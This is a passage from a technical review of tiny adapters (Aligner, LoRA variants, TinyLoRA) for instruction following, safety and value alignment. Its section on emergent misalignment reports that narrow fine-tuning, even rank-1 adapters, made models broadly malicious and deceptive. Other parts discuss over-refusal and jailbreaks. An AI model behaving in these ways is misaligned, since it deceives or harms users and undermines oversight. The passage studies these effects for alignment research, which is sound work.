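| FourierFT | LLaMA 2 7B | Alpaca | 64,000 | Vicuna | 7.49 | 7.35 (33.5M) |
| FourierFT | LLaMA 2 13B | Alpaca | 80,000 | MT-Bench | 5.82 | 5.80 (52.4M) |
| FourierFT | LLaMA 2 13B | Alpaca | 80,000 | Vicuna | 7.92 | 7.89 (52.4M) |
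| LoReFT, half rank | LLaMA 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.13M | AlpacaEval | 84.1% | 81.5% (8.4M) |
| LoReFT | LLaMA 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.26M | AlpacaEval | 85.6% | 81.5% (8.4M) |
| RED | LLaMA 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.26M | AlpacaEval | 81.7% | 81.5% (8.4M) |
| Uni-LoRA | LLaMA 2 7B | Alpaca, cleaned | 0.52M | MT-Bench, single-turn | 5.58 | 5.62 (159.9M) |
| Uni-LoRA | LLaMA 2 7B | Alpaca, cleaned | 0.52M | MT-Bench, multi-turn | 3.56 | 3.23 (159.9M) |
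| Uni-LoRA | LLaMA 2 13B | Alpaca, cleaned | 1.0M | MT-Bench, single-turn | 6.34 | 6.20 (250.3M) |
| Uni-LoRA | LLaMA 2 13B | Alpaca, cleaned | 1.0M | MT-Bench, multi-turn | 4.43 | 4.13 (250.3M) |
| VeRA | LLaMA 2 7B | Alpaca, cleaned | 1.6M | MT-Bench | 5.08 | 5.19 (159.9M) |
| VeRA | LLaMA 2 13B | Alpaca, cleaned | 2.4M | MT-Bench | 5.93 | 5.77 (250.3M) |

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same test. LoRA on LLaMA 2 7B scored 5.19 in the VeRA paper and 5.62 when Li and colleagues closely followed its setup. They suspect that GPT-4 had changed in the meantime. On the Vicuna questions, LoRA averaged 5.63 in the Aligner paper and 7.35 in the FourierFT paper. Both differences are larger than any single-turn difference between a small adapter and LoRA within one of these papers.

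The Uni-LoRA experiments include a baseline score from before fine-tuning, which Aligner's instruction-following tests lack. LLaMA 2 7B started with a very low score of 1.31 on single-turn questions, so training 520,000 parameters produced almost all of LoRA's improvement. Matching LoRA on this kind of test therefore requires a large improvement over the starting model.

The LoRA baselines make the savings look larger than they are. At 7B, VeRA and Uni-LoRA have about 1% and 0.3% as many parameters as their baseline, which is LoRA at rank 64 in nearly every weight matrix. Rank-1 LoRA on the query and value matrices has as few parameters as Uni-LoRA (0.52 million) and might have done as well on Alpaca. In the FourierFT experiments, cutting LoRA from 159.9 to 33.5 million parameters barely changed its scores. VeRA and FourierFT beat LoRA at equal size on GLUE tasks, but these papers don't make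 that comparison for instruction following.

FourierFT provides the broadest evidence that fewer than 100,000 trainable parameters can come close to LoRA. It scored close to LoRA across four models (the two in the table and their LLaMA 1 predecessors) and two sets of questions. The paper claims that FourierFT surpasses LoRA, but its reported variation for FourierFT, between 0.3 and 0.8 points, is larger than every difference between the two methods. The results therefore support only the conclusion that they perform roughly the same. The evidence is also limited to one model family, one set of training data and one judge.

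At 130,000 to 260,000 parameters, all the comparisons with LoRA use LLaMA 2 7B, and the evidence for LoReFT comes from AlpacaEval alone. LoReFT's lead of about four points over LoRA is the largest in the table, and LoReFT kept a small lead, scoring 81.9%, when trained on only 1,000 examples. But the *ReFT* researchers copied LoRA's score from the RED paper instead of running LoRA themselves. They tuned LoReFT's settings on Alpaca, which avoids tuning on the test, but they didn't tune LoRA's. RED's lead of 0.2 points over LoRA is too small to mean much, but Wu and colleagues also report that RED did about as well as LoRA on MT-Bench's single-turn questions.

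With 0.5 to 2.4 million parameters, Uni-LoRA and VeRA mostly scored close to LoRA. The largest shortfall was on the original LLaMA 7B, where VeRA scored 4.77 and LoRA scored 5.03. These comparisons rely on MT-Bench and cleaned Alpaca data. The gap may be clearer on harder tasks. With Gemma 7B, Uni-LoRA scored 28.9% on MATH and LoRA scored 31.3%, although Uni-LoRA was slightly ahead on the easier GSM8K.

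None of these experiments tests a pure constant shift on instruction following, and none uses close to 5,000 parameters. Researchers could test FourierFT at that size by training 79 coefficients for each of 64 matrices in LLaMA 2 7B, for a total of 5,056 parameters, the same number as one-token Aligner. On GLUE, 50 coefficients per matrix were enough to match or beat rank-1 LoRA on most tasks. If FourierFT clearly beat Aligner on instructions, responding to the input would matter more than the parameter count. If the two scored the same, a constant shift would be enough for that test.

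## Value alignment with very few parameters

A model can follow an instruction exactly and still give an answer that most people would object to, such as a well-written threat. Value alignment is training meant to prevent this. In principle it covers everything people care about in a model's behaviour, but experiments with small adapters usually measure only one of these abilities:

- refusing harmful requests, scored by sending the model such requests and counting the safe answers;
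- ranking answers as people do, which DPO trains directly;
- acting on values in new situations, such as giving honest advice on a subject that the training examples never touched.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal score but is useless. A model trained with DPO can rank a good answer above a bad one and still write something worse than either, because the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of those two answers change relative to each other.

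How much a refusal improves an alignment score depends on the benchmark. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misbehaviour. It counts a refusal as a good answer for four of them, including dangerous content and abuse. It excludes refusals for the other four (deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination) because they contain nothing to compare with the correct answer. An adapter that only taught a model to refuse could therefore improve four scores and leave the other four unchanged.

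### Aligner's safety test

Zhou and colleagues trained one-token Aligner, LLaMA-Adapter and LoRA with DPO on the safety preferences in PKU-Beaver, using 160,000 samples for each method. The dataset contains pairs of answers, with labels for which answer is safer and whether each is safe. Because the safer answer in a pair can still be unsafe, they removed pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, but they did not test whether this helped.

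GPT-4 then judged the safety of the models' answers in each category of harm. One-token Aligner did about as well as LoRA, with some variation between categories, and at least as well as LLaMA-Adapter. It compared better with LoRA here than on instruction following, where it trailed LoRA at both model sizes. The safety result is harder to check, because the paper presents it as a chart and gives no win counts or scores in the text.

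The baselines differ from those in the instruction-following test. Zhou and colleagues expected Aligner to fail here, so they planned a comparison between LLaMA-Adapter and rank-4 LoRA, and enlarged LLaMA-Adapter to 17 prefix tokens per layer to make the sizes match:

$$17 \times 30 \times 4{,}096 + 960 = 2{,}089{,}920$$

Rank-4 LoRA on the query and value matrices has 2,097,152 parameters, but the paper's captions give the LoRA model 4 million, which is the rank-8 size, so it is unclear which rank was tested. Either way, Aligner has at least 400 times fewer parameters. The enlarged LLaMA-Adapter is not necessarily a stronger baseline than the usual one, since extra prefix tokens may need different training settings.

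The experiment covered only safety. The paper reports no test of whether the models stayed helpful after preference training or began to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal is a particular concern with one-token Aligner because, within a layer, it adds the same vector to harmless and harmful requests. The printed examples are somewhat reassuring. When a prompt claimed that old people can't learn anything, the Aligner model disagreed and described what older people contribute, and the LoRA model answered similarly.

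Zhou and colleagues conclude that Aligner learned human values and can apply them. The examples fit equally well with a weaker explanation, which is that the model could already write such replies and DPO made them more likely. A later section discusses whether this would make values a matter of form. Zhou and colleagues also point out that preference training often uses millions of samples, so a single token might fall behind on larger datasets.

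### Refusals from rank-1 LoRA

Later work on reasoning models also found that a small update can teach refusal. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the training that gives them this ability often makes them less safe. Developers can add safety training afterwards, but this tends to lower reasoning scores, a loss known as the safety tax.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid the tax with rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices. They fine-tuned three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by a one-sentence thought that the model should not answer. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the models' answers to harmful requests from two benchmarks.

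LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but full fine-tuning clearly lowered their reasoning scores. With LoRA, scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. There were small losses, for example in programming with the 14B model, while the 7B model improved.

Part of that tax may be over-refusal rather than lost ability. In an appendix, Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer programming problems unless the test forced it to start with code. LoRA's good programming scores are therefore indirect evidence that it didn't make the models refuse ordinary tasks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

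The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same learning rate, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning, so a rate that suits LoRA could change a fully trainable model too much. LoRA also ran for ten epochs and full fine-tuning for five, with a checkpoint after each epoch, so LoRA had twice as many checkpoints that could combine safety and reasoning well.

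Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest update that still worked, using the 14B model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on mathematics problems and nearly the best on science questions.
- **Matrices.** Adding the attention matrices to the MLP matrices made little difference. Of the three matrices in each MLP, the up projection, which expands the token's vector, was enough by itself. It even did better than all three together on the programming tests, while the other two did worse when trained alone.
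- **Layers.** Training 16 middle layers out of 48 worked about as well as training all of them on mathematics and science, and slightly less well on programming. Early or late layers gave clearly worse results.

A rank-1 update can still have many parameters. The model's token vectors have 5,120 entries and its MLPs expand them to 13,824, so a rank-1 update to one MLP matrix has 18,944 parameters. Updating all three matrices in 48 layers takes 2.7 million parameters. The smallest version that worked updates only the up projections in 16 layers and takes 303,104 parameters, still 60 times as many as one-token Aligner.

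These results make Aligner's results more plausible. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier studies in which a single direction in a model's internal vectors controlled most of its refusals. If the frozen model has such a direction, a constant shift may be enough to make refusals more likely, as in the earlier example of the refusal neuron.

### Why excess rank could do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the advantage of low rank with a simplified model in which each task is a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ represents an existing ability that training should preserve, such as reasoning, and $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$ represents the behaviour to learn, such as refusing. The two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Training starts from $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ and uses only data for the new task. In that data, the directions that matter for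 the old task contain only faint noise.

On this data, anything the old matrix computes from the noise is an error. Full fine-tuning removes the error by erasing $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, so the model learns the new task and forgets the old one. LoRA can change only $r$ directions. If the new task needs $r_{\text{ft}}$ of them, training uses the rest to erase the strongest parts of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$. Apart from a term that becomes negligible when the noise is faint, the resulting loss on the old task is at most

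$$L_{\text{base}} \le C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{ft}}}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \text{intdim}(\Theta) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

$C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The intrinsic dimension, $\text{intdim}$, is 1 if the matrix acts along only one direction and 100 if it acts along a hundred directions with equal strength.

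Suppose refusing needs one direction and the adapter has rank 4, so three directions are left over. If reasoning has an intrinsic dimension of 100, the loss on reasoning is at most 3% of $C$. If its intrinsic dimension is 10, the loss can reach 30% of $C$. When the rank is too low for the new task, the loss on that task is at least $C\,(1 - r/\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{ft}}))$. The theory therefore favours LoRA when the new behaviour is simple and the existing ability is complex.

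Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a real model by giving safety training to Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that does not reason at length. LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and performance on three language-understanding tasks. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, so excess rank damages it more.

The formula doesn't explain this failure very well. If the adapter was rank 1, as in most of the experiments, it had no excess rank in the simplified model, because any new task needs at least one direction. The explanation could still hold for a whole network, where rank 1 in every MLP matrix may be more than safety requires. The result with 16 of the 48 layers supports this. But the model was also much smaller than the other three, and the tests were different. A reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model of the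 same size would make a cleaner comparison.

### Safety and helpfulness together

Training a model to be safer can make it less helpful, and vice versa. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) examined this in more than 300 LoRA and QLoRA experiments on 7B models. The models in the table were trained using DPO with a rank-16 adapter. They then continued 1,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text, and the table gives a classifier's scores for those continuations. Higher scores mean less toxic text.

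| Preferences used in DPO | Mistral 7B, pretrained only | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.255 | 1.273 |
| Harmlessness | −3.701 | 3.520 |
| Helpfulness | −9.375 | 2.170 |
| Both, mixed | −9.419 | −0.025 |

DPO made the instruction-tuned model less toxic with either set of preferences alone, but the mixture left it worse than before. Every version of DPO failed badly on the pretrained model, which had no instruction tuning. The researchers suspect that such a model can't represent the preferences well enough for DPO to work, and they recommend SFT first. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed in any of these runs. For the pretrained model, it stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 even as the toxicity score collapsed, so stable MMLU accuracy doesn't show that preference training went well.

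Merging separately trained adapters worked better than mixing their training data. The merged harmlessness and helpfulness versions of the instruction-tuned model scored 3.717 on toxicity and won 15.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, both slightly higher than either version alone. The two sets of preferences can therefore coexist in one set of weights, and training on the mixed data likely failed because the examples conflicted. Limited adapter capacity is another possible reason, since merging two rank-16 updates can produce a rank-32 update.

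The smallest adapter tested with DPO had rank 8, so the experiments don't show whether a few thousand parameters could hold both preferences. Aligner's safety test doesn't either, because it used only one preference. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* (2023) handles several preferences differently, with a separate control token for each. It first trains the control tokens, using prompt tuning or LoRA, but then fine-tunes the model too, so it provides no evidence that the tokens alone would be enough.

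### Choosing between values

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tested whether small adapters can teach a model which of two values matters more, whereas refusal data teach it what to avoid. They generated 12,000 dilemmas, each a conflict between two of these values: honesty, justice and respect for autonomy. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The model answers only "A" or "B".

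Agarwal and Choudhury trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each pair of values, they always rewarded the same one and never named it. The rank-4 adapter for the 1B model has about 590,000 parameters. Before training, both models mostly chose whichever option came first. Afterwards, they chose the intended value in more than 98% of the generated test dilemmas and more than 90% of 60 dilemmas written by people. GPT-5 mini, a much stronger model, when prompted to choose justice over honesty, did so in 72.8% of the English dilemmas.

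The human-written dilemmas are a limited test of whether the model acts on values in new situations. The stories are new, but the format and the pair of values are the same as in training, and the dilemmas don't test whether the model can recognize that a situation involves a moral choice.

Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to reverse a preference without further training. Subtracting the adapter's whole weight change from the base model produced garbage, because the change also contained the ability to answer in the right format. To isolate that ability, they averaged the weight changes of two adapters with opposite preferences, so that the preferences roughly cancelled and the shared part, $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$, remained. They removed this part from the original weight change to get $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ and built a new model:

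$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \gamma_1\,\Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2\,\Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the base model, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are strengths chosen on separate dilemmas. The reversed 3B models were nearly as accurate as models trained directly on the opposite preference, except for one pair of values in Hindi, where they reached 85% of those models' accuracy. The reversed 1B models reached at least 80% of the accuracy of their directly trained counterparts.

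Reversal does not by itself show that a model values justice more. With only two options, a model that has learned to recognise the honest choice and pick the other one would get the same score.

A harder test was to combine preferences. If one weight change makes a model put honesty above justice and another makes it put justice above autonomy, adding the two might make it put honesty above autonomy. The combined models performed close to chance. The weight changes for different pairs were also nearly perpendicular, with angles above 80 degrees. The adapters seem to have learned separate rules for separate conflicts rather than positions on a common scale of values, which is less than people usually expect when they say that a model has learned a value.

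### Small updates that make a model worse

Some of the clearest evidence that a small update can change behaviour broadly comes from emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in 2025. Their 2026 paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describes how fine-tuning on insecure code led a model to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, two other 2025 studies, by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, found that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the effect.

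In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training one rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on risky financial advice. Such an adapter on a single matrix of that model has between 6,144 and 18,944 parameters, depending on the matrix, which is close to the size of one-token Aligner. The change can also take the same form as Aligner's. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from a rank-1 adapter and used it to steer the original model.

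Drake and Eberstadt found that lower rank can make the problem worse. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code and asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. A judge model rated 10.4% of the answers as misaligned after training at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. After full fine-tuning, the average over four runs was 0.3%. The model wrote insecure code more often at higher ranks, though the increase was uneven.

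The proposed explanation is that pretraining had already given the model a direction for a generally malicious character. Such a character writes insecure code some of the time, so strengthening it helps fit the training data and takes little capacity. An adapter with more capacity can learn the coding habit itself and relies less on the character. If this is right, a very small adapter risks fitting narrow data by changing a much broader trait.

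The evidence for this risk is still limited. Each rank had only one run. The adapters covered every linear layer, so even the rank-1 version had about 8.4 million parameters. The experiment therefore compared LoRA ranks but did not test adapters with a few thousand parameters. The pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B models of the same family. Full fine-tuning is not always safer either, since training on openly harmful medical advice made the 32B model misaligned even when every weight was trainable. Drake and Eberstadt also found that higher ranks fitted the training data more closely, so the results may depend on how far training had gone as well as on rank.

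Emergent misalignment also affects refusal differently from other values. Rao and colleagues found that their training changed answers to harmless questions but had little effect on how the model handled harmful requests. A test with only harmful requests, like those in the refusal experiments, would have missed most of the damage. An overall score can also miss differences between models. Across eight models and 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in whether they deceived, flattered or gave dangerous advice.

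### Whether small means shallow

A shallow change could mean one that affects few situations, one that acts only on the first words of an answer, or one that further training easily removes. We can't determine from the parameter count alone whether a change is shallow in any of these senses.

The rank-1 results and the Golden Gate Bridge experiment both show that a small change can affect a model's behavior in many situations. In the value dilemmas, however, adapters with far more parameters learned preferences that did not combine. The behavior rewarded by the training data and the model's existing representations seem to matter more than adapter size.

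Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. That finding concerns safety training in general, so it gives no reason to think that the effects of small adapters are more limited to those tokens than the effects of large ones. Refusal data may encourage this limitation whatever the adapter's size, because the first sentence usually determines whether an answer is a refusal. Aligner's longer replies to biased prompts might involve changes beyond the first few tokens, but nobody appears to have measured how its effect changes during an answer.

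Durability is also a general problem, because further training can weaken the safety behaviour of aligned models, including those aligned by full fine-tuning. An experiment by Rao and colleagues shows that durability is hard to measure. They misaligned a model with bad financial advice, then trained it on good advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist later bad advice. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice misaligned the model again.

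None of these studies compares a few-thousand-parameter adapter with ordinary LoRA on breadth or durability after both reach the same refusal score. Such a comparison could train both on the same preference data, then test them on harmless requests that sound dangerous, ordinary questions where honesty matters, and the later parts of long answers. If one-token Aligner matched LoRA on all of these, that would be much stronger evidence of value alignment than Aligner's 2023 safety scores.

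## How much information alignment has to add

The number of parameters gives only a rough idea of how much an adapter can learn, because training may put a lot of information into each parameter or almost none. Bits are a more precise measure. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Researchers can use bits to compare an adapter's capacity with the information its training supplies. By this measure, learning from rewards needs very little capacity, and imitating example answers can need much more.

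### What an adapter can hold and what training supplies

An adapter with $n$ trainable parameters at 16 bits each has only $2^{16n}$ possible settings, so no training method can store more than $16n$ bits in it. The practical limit is probably lower. Thinking Machines Lab uses a 2024 finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this after very long training on synthetic data containing a known amount of information. The figure may not apply to a small adapter on a frozen model.

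For SFT, the loss can be used to estimate how much information the data contains. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store each token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Adding these up over the first pass through a dataset gives roughly its compressed size, an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. The usual figure is around 1 bit per token, so a thousand 300-token answers contain about 300,000 bits. Much of that is incidental wording that a model doesn't need to learn to answer well. According to the lab, how much a model has to store to do well on new questions is an open problem.

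Reinforcement learning supplies far less. In a policy-gradient method, the common kind for language models, the model writes an answer and receives a single reward at the end. The update is a product, $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$. The first factor, $S$, is the direction that would make this answer more likely, and it depends only on the model and the answer. The second, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the answer did than expected. Everything the update reveals about the reward rule $R$ therefore passes through that one number:

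$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

$I$ is the information that $G$ carries about $R$, and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If an answer can only be right or wrong, an episode (one answer and its reward) supplies at most about 1 bit, however long the answer is. It supplies less when the result is predictable. A model that succeeds 3% of the time gets about 0.19 bits per answer, and one that always fails gets none.

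### Where LoRA runs out of room

These estimates imply that a small LoRA will underperform full fine-tuning on a large SFT dataset but match it in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab tested both predictions with ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each rank.

The SFT test used one epoch of Tulu 3, a large and varied collection of instructions and answers. At first, every rank followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. The lower ranks then fell behind, at a point that depended on the rank. Their loss kept falling, but by less with each step. Rank-1 LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits each, they can hold 6 million bits, about as much information as 6 million tokens supply. The lab measured loss on text and did not compare the models' answers, so a user might not notice the gap.

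In reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as the noise in the results could show. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits to an adapter with 3 million parameters. In a larger run with Qwen3 8B on harder problems, adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning. Models trained either way began to write longer solutions and revisit their mistakes. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, describes a small replication of Thinking Machines Lab's result, in which rank-1 LoRA followed the reward curve of full fine-tuning for 500 steps on SmolLM3 3B.

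The lab also predicts that low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes.

If each parameter can store 2 bits, the 320,000 bits of the MATH run would fit into 160,000 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the rank-1 adapter has. Standard LoRA applied to every matrix cannot have that few parameters, so testing the idea further required different adapters.

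### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ each have one side as long as the model's internal vectors, which is why even rank 1 takes thousands of parameters per weight matrix. *LoRA-XS* (2024) avoids this by taking the two long matrices from the frozen weights. Singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result to one direction of the output. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest channels and puts a small matrix $R$ between their inputs and outputs. Training changes nothing except $R$:

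$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the input directions, $\Sigma$ holds the strengths, and the columns of $U$ are the output directions. With $r = 1$, $R$ is a single number, and setting it to 0.1 makes the strongest channel 10% stronger. With $r = 2$, $R$ has four numbers, two of which each connect one channel's input direction to the other channel's output direction.

At rank $r$, LoRA-XS trains $r^2$ parameters per weight matrix, however wide the model is. LLaMA 2 7B has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, so LoRA-XS trains 224 parameters at rank 1 and 5,600 at rank 5. The rank-5 version has slightly more parameters than one-token Aligner.

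TinyLoRA goes lower still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, keep the LoRA-XS formula but build $R$ as a weighted sum of random matrices $P_i$ that never change:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Training changes only the $u$ weights $v_i$, and many weight matrices can share them. Each trained weight then adjusts many matrices at once, in random directions fixed before training. If every matrix in the model shares a single weight, the adapter has only one trainable parameter. The 13-parameter version in the paper's title is consistent with using one weight for every 16 matrices, which would take 13 weights to cover the 196 matrices in Qwen2.5 7B.

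Morris and colleagues also tested how to allocate a fixed number of parameters, and found that giving small groups of matrices their own parameters worked better than sharing a longer list across more matrices. Sharing therefore hurt performance in TinyLoRA but made almost no difference in Uni-LoRA. Both results are weak evidence about sharing in Aligner, which trains the direction itself instead of choosing among random ones.

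### Thirteen parameters on school mathematics

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on GSM8K using either SFT on the example solutions or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. They searched for the best learning rate at every adapter size and averaged the results over three runs.

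| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits hold at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The reinforcement learning run went through 7,500 problems three times with four answers each, for a total of 90,000 episodes and up to 90,000 bits of reward. The adapter could store at most about 0.2% of that. One bit per episode is therefore a very loose upper limit on what the adapter has to store, presumably because most of the rewards reinforce the same few changes.

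The two 13-parameter adapters have the same capacity, so capacity alone can't explain why SFT did worse. Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each method trains the adapter to learn. An example solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so SFT also trains the adapter to reproduce its phrasing, layout and order of steps. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to success appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects cancel out over many samples.

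The training data could also explain part of the gap. SFT trained the model on solutions someone else had written, whereas reinforcement learning trained it on its own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Running SFT on only the model's own correct answers would separate the two explanations.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting score. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, the paper gives the same model a pre-training-run score of 88.2% on GSM8K, taken from another team's work. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 91.7%. The paper doesn't explain why the untrained model scores 76% in one setup and 88.2% in the other. Differences in prompts and answer checking can easily cause a gap that large. If 88.2% is closer to what the model could already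 do, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters added about 3 points of ability instead of 15, and SFT may have made the model worse.

The model had more room to improve on a harder set of six mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 40.3% before training. Its average rose to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, but this estimate calls for caution because the untrained and full fine-tuning scores again come from the other team.

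When Morris and colleagues limited the size of the adapter file, 32-bit parameters gave better results than twice as many 16-bit ones. If each parameter could hold only 2 useful bits, the extra precision should have been wasted, though it may have helped training by keeping very small updates from being rounded away. The 2-bit figure is only a guess for adapters this small because no one has measured it directly, so the storage size is a safer upper limit on how much information they hold.

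### Models that barely moved

All of these scores come from Qwen models. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to do equally well, and they hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say one possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, October 2026) tested TinyLoRA more widely, on ten models from four families. The paper's own method, LlMBO, replaces gradients with Bayesian optimization, which works well only when there are few numbers to choose. It tries one setting of the trainable numbers, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, updates a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the numbers, and picks a promising setting to try next.

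Training up to four parameters with GRPO changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. LlMBO did about as well as GRPO on these models, so a weak training method is unlikely to be the main problem. Rank-32 LoRA, also trained with GRPO, raised GSM8K accuracy by about 19 points for both Llama and Mistral, but by only about 2 points for DeepSeek.

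TinyLoRA's poor results with Llama do not seem to come from a shortage of information, because LoRA gained 19 points from equally sparse rewards. Llama solved only about 3% of its training problems. In 90% of its groups, all four answers received the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's random directions apparently could not make the useful changes.

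A count of bits therefore means little without knowing which adapters the bits can select. A few dozen bits can specify a good adapter only if the fixed part of the design includes one among the options. It apparently did for Qwen but not for Llama or Mistral. Kulkarni and colleagues also shared a single list of numbers across every matrix and set the learning rate by a rule instead of a search. They do not claim that their scores match TinyLoRA's best possible results.

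In their experiments, Qwen2.5 7B without instruction training initially solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it sampled tokens from its probabilities, and 88.0% when it always took the most likely token. Training 16 parameters with GRPO raised the first score by 12.7 points and the second by only 0.5. On this test, the adapter mostly made the model more reliable at giving the answers that were already most likely. Such a change may need very little information, because the model could already produce the better answers.

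On MATH problems, the number of trainable parameters mattered more. Sampled accuracy rose by 6.9 points with 4 parameters, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with rank-32 LoRA (81 million parameters). Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the model in Morris and colleagues' main experiment, gained at most 1.2 points with up to four parameters, and LoRA added only 2.9 on MATH. The instruct model had little left to gain in this setup, which better fits the higher of its two starting scores.

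### Task complexity

The experiments so far measure the size of one kind of adapter at a time. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that covers any way of adapting a model. They wanted a precise version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

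$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P$ is any computer program that can use the model, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. If a one-line prompt gets a model to 90% on a test, the complexity of scoring 90% is at most the combined length of that prompt and the code to run it. The weights $\theta$ and standard software libraries don't count towards the length, and neither does the work of finding the program.

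No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, so researchers can only look for short programs that work. Each one they find gives an upper limit on the minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. The first contains a compressed prompt. The second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains the weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

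Full fine-tuning may add little information even though it changes every weight. Anyone with the original model and the same examples can repeat the training, so training adds no more information than the compressed examples and a short script contain. The largest dataset in the study comes to about 30 million bits and the smallest model has 3 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning on that data would add at most about a hundredth of a bit per parameter.

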